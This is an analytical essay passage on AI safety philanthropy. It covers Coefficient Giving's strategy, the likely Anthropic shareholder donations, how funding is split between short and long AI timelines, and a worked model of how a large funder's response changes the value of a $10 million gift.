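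Coefficient Giving was less explicit a year earlier. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it noted that many experts expected smarter-than-human AI within a decade, and argued that new donors had a narrow window in which to make an outsized difference. It did not divide its budget by when such AI might arrive. Of the nine past successes it gave as examples, only support for doctorates is clearly slow to produce results, and it was listed with grants for people changing careers, which produce results sooner. The rest include benchmarks, public data on AI, research fellowships and policy work on computer chips. A list of successes is biased against slow work, though, because a slow project funded in 2022 has had little time to succeed.

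Coefficient Giving also admitted that it had been slow to respond as better AI made technical safety research more productive. It spent 2025 catching up. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that research in the meantime.

Shorter timelines have also changed how the staff find projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, describes a shift from assessing applications to spotting gaps, recruiting founders and helping to set up new organisations. This takes far more staff time per dollar, and the team closed a call for proposals to free up time for it. So the largest funder has responded to short timelines partly by founding organisations, which Ord lists as slow work. This approach is easier to reconcile with Ord's view if new organisations can start quickly. Coefficient Giving approved the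 money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, though recruiting mathematicians and getting useful results from them will take much longer.

According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities are speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and safety controls built into hardware. Campaigns for laws like these usually count as a mix of short-timeline and long-timeline work.

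### Money from Anthropic's shareholders

The funders are already planning for much more money. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow before that money arrives, because they need time to hire and plan, and it thinks resources received now are worth more than resources received in two years.

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 created most of the potential new money. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out who has promised what.

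| Source | Estimated value | When the money can move | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet | The company has already contributed the shares |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Mostly by mid-May 2027 | Pledged through a company programme |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $53 billion at about $95 a share | Depends on employees' gifts | One or three shares for each share pledged |
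| Seven co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Partly around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Not legally binding |

Without the co-founders, a $10 change in the share price changes the total by about $16 billion. The company may add another 2 per cent of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund each time its value rises by 50 per cent. Some staff already had cash before the offering. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a sale in early 2026 in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares.

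Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Canelakes's list of Anthropic's own gifts and pledges in 2026 includes $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at non-profits, $50 million for Bay Area charities and $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last is clearly AI safety work in the sense donors usually mean, and it makes up 9 per cent of the four combined. Employees may give differently, but many of them also care about global poverty and animal welfare.

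The money may also move slowly. Donors can leave shares indefinitely in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction before any charity receives the money. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, moving another $1 billion a year would take about 33 new grantmakers, perhaps as many as the whole field had in March. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the money might take years to deploy.

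If new funding is slow to start, scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late would be less neglected than those in which it arrives early. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Suppose that 5 per cent of this, or $2 billion a year, goes to AI safety and begins to have an effect in mid-2028, while existing funders keep spending $1.8 billion a year.

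| Date when AI arrives | Total spent by then without new money | Total with new money | Value that the next dollar keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | $3.6 billion | $4.6 billion | 78% |
| End of 2038 | $21.6 billion | $42.6 billion | 51% |

The last column uses Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns and counts all spending from December 2026. The 5 per cent share is invented, but any steady flow that starts late has a similar effect. Here it makes a dollar for early arrival about 1.5 times as attractive as before, relative to a dollar for late arrival.

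A fall in AI shares could undo this. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would shrink both today's largest sources of money and the new ones. Long-timeline work would then be much more neglected than it appears in the table, and money already spent on short-timeline work could not be recovered.

Some groups also won't receive the new money. Groups that investigate or campaign against AI companies may refuse donations from those companies' employees, as METR does. The shareholders may prefer technical research to laws that slow AI down.

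### Whether the field is betting on early arrival

In his essay for Forethought, Ord wrote that people already working on AI risk hedge strongly towards early arrival and may be betting on it, while governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He wasn't sure, because the full range of work is hard to see. His main evidence was that he sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones. Delaney thought it would be interesting to analyse how the safety community divides its effort, and the grant records provide some of the data for that.

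Whether a funder is hedging or betting depends on how its split compares with the share a sensible hedge would give to work for early arrival. Under Ord's forecast, transformative AI has about a one-in-four chance of arriving by the end of 2031. Suppose that late arrival means the end of 2038 and that funders spend $1.8 billion every year. The best-split formula would then give early-arrival work a quarter of all the money, or $5.4 billion over twelve years. Funders would have to spend that in the first five years, when their total spending would be $9 billion, so early-arrival work should get 60 per cent of the money until the end of 2031. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reports it, early-arrival work should get all of the money in that period.

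A field that spends half its money preparing for AI to arrive early is hedging modestly, even by Ord's forecast. This assumes that each dollar helps in only one scenario. If the early work also helps when AI arrives later, as Greenblatt expects, the best share for it is even higher.

Somewhere between 14 and 83 per cent of Coefficient Giving's funding goes to work that produces results quickly. That range includes 60 per cent, so the records can't establish whether its funding is a bet on when advanced AI will arrive. The share is also an imperfect guide to how much funding is aimed at early arrival. Epoch AI's records of AI progress, for example, are useful now but may be more useful in 2040, when they will cover a longer period.

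Coefficient Giving's team structure is better evidence. It has a team for short timelines and describes no equivalent for long timelines, but its other teams hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving, which supplies more than half of the field's money, therefore seems much more to be hedging than betting on one timeline, though smaller funders could still be making such a bet.

The commenter on Ord's essay who called for more work to delay AI also said that the community does not hedge well, because it puts so much of its effort into solving alignment. This criticism is about which work people fund in case AI arrives early, and it could be valid even if the amount they spend is about right. For example, a field could spend 60 per cent of its money on early arrival but put nearly all of that money into the wrong work.

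Jurkovic also thinks that most people doing non-technical AI safety work are not on course to achieve anything useful within six to twelve months. Jurkovic and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because they have such different dates in mind that the same portfolio can look recklessly short-term to Ord and far too slow to Jurkovic. For example, a project that takes eighteen months counts as quick by the rule used here and fits a hedge against arrival before 2032, but it would miss Jurkovic's deadline.

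Ord's view that the wider world does too little to prepare for early arrival has more support, although the figures cover AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving estimates that the $9–15 billion philanthropists gave to limit climate change in 2023 was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The $0.5 billion they gave to AI safety in 2025 was less than 0.1 per cent of American charitable giving that year. With so little money outside the specialist field, both early and late arrival are probably neglected. Ord can therefore be right that society should prepare more for early arrival, even if a specialist donor should look for neglected work that takes longer to have an effect.

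### When a large funder responds

A donor who finds a neglected project still has to ask what larger funders will do about the gift. Coefficient Giving might have planned to give a charity $5 million and reduce that to $4 million after someone else gives $1 million. The gift then leaves the charity no richer and in effect pays for whatever Coefficient Giving does with the million it has saved. In general:

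value of a $1 gift = *v* × (1 − *w*) + *b* × *w*

Here *v* is the value of giving the charity another dollar, *w* is how much the large funder withdraws in response, and *b* is the value of a dollar in the large funder's next-best use. If the large funder adds money instead, *w* is negative. Suppose *b* is 1 and *v* is 3, so a dollar does three times as much good at the charity as in the large funder's next-best use.

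| Large funder's response to a $1 gift | Value of the gift |
|---|---|
| Adds $1 | 5 |
| None | 3 |
| Withdraws 50 cents | 2 |
| Withdraws $1 | 1 |

Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want it to supply only a minority of their money, so a dollar from another donor can allow Coefficient Giving to give about one dollar more. This preference is common in policy work, where a group's influence may depend on who funds it. Some groups on the political right need donors on the right, and European groups benefit from European donors. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give, declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding.

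For these reasons, Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant. Coefficient Giving had an interest in attracting donors, and its spending has almost tripled since then, so donors can't assume that the same opportunities remain. The claim is still plausible for groups that Good Ventures can't or won't fund, since a larger budget doesn't help them.

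A funding gap can have less promising causes. In the comments on the grantmaker post, one reader said five organisations, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research, could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants other donors, its extra projects fall below the funder's standard, it has only recently found a use for more money, or nobody has had time to assess its renewal. In the last two cases, a donation may only bring forward money that the organisation would have received anyway.

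However, spending money sooner can be valuable. If AI arrives in two years, a research team that can hire six months sooner gains a quarter of the remaining time. Saved money may also sit unused, with millions of dollars delayed another year for each grantmaker a funder lacks. This delay lowers *b* in the formula, so a gift that makes a large funder withdraw is worth even less than the table implies.

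### An example with $10 million

Suppose the donor spent ten years in the civil service of a middle-sized European country. The donor has three candidates and has already weighted the value of each by the chances that advanced AI arrives early or late. The figures are invented, and a value of 1 is what a dollar is worth in Coefficient Giving's next-best grant.

| Candidate | Value per dollar before any response | Expected response to a $1 gift | Value per dollar afterwards | Most it can use |
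|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra places on a large fellowship | 2.5 | Coefficient Giving withdraws 80 cents | 1.3 | $10 million |
| Independent team that tests models | 2.0 | Coefficient Giving adds 50 cents | 2.5 | $6 million |
| New AI policy institute in the donor's country | 2.2 | None | 2.2 | $10 million |

The fellowship looks best until the donor accounts for the response, which puts it last. The donor should give $6 million to the testing team, which then has all it can use, and $4 million to the institute. These two gifts do as much good as $23.8 million of Coefficient Giving's next-best grants, compared with $13 million if the donor gave everything to the fellowship.

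The result is a 60-40 split between work that produces results quickly and slower work. The ratio follows from how much money the testing team can use, not from a choice by the donor. If the team could use $10 million, it should get the whole budget.

The institute ranks above the fellowship only because the donor knows the country. If a stranger would pick a good founder half the time and otherwise achieve nothing, the institute would be worth 1.1 per dollar to that stranger, less than the fellowship. Large funders have too little of this kind of knowledge. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps for which Coefficient Giving gets few promising applications, including policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, and software to keep AI development secure.

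The donor should still check for other funders in the same niche. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on countries other than the United States and China, with applications due in October 2026. If Astralis is about to fund a similar institute, the donor's $4 million may pay for a duplicate. A donor without specialist knowledge could start with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommends grants beyond those Tallinn planned to pay for, though some of those funding gaps will have closed since.

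Other funders' expected responses matter as much as the estimates of value. If Coefficient Giving would withdraw 80 cents from the testing team for each dollar the donor gives, instead of adding 50 cents, the team's figure would fall from 2.5 to 1.2 and the whole $10 million should go to the institute. Before giving, the donor should ask the team how much of its budget it will accept from one source, and ask Coefficient Giving what it plans to give next year.
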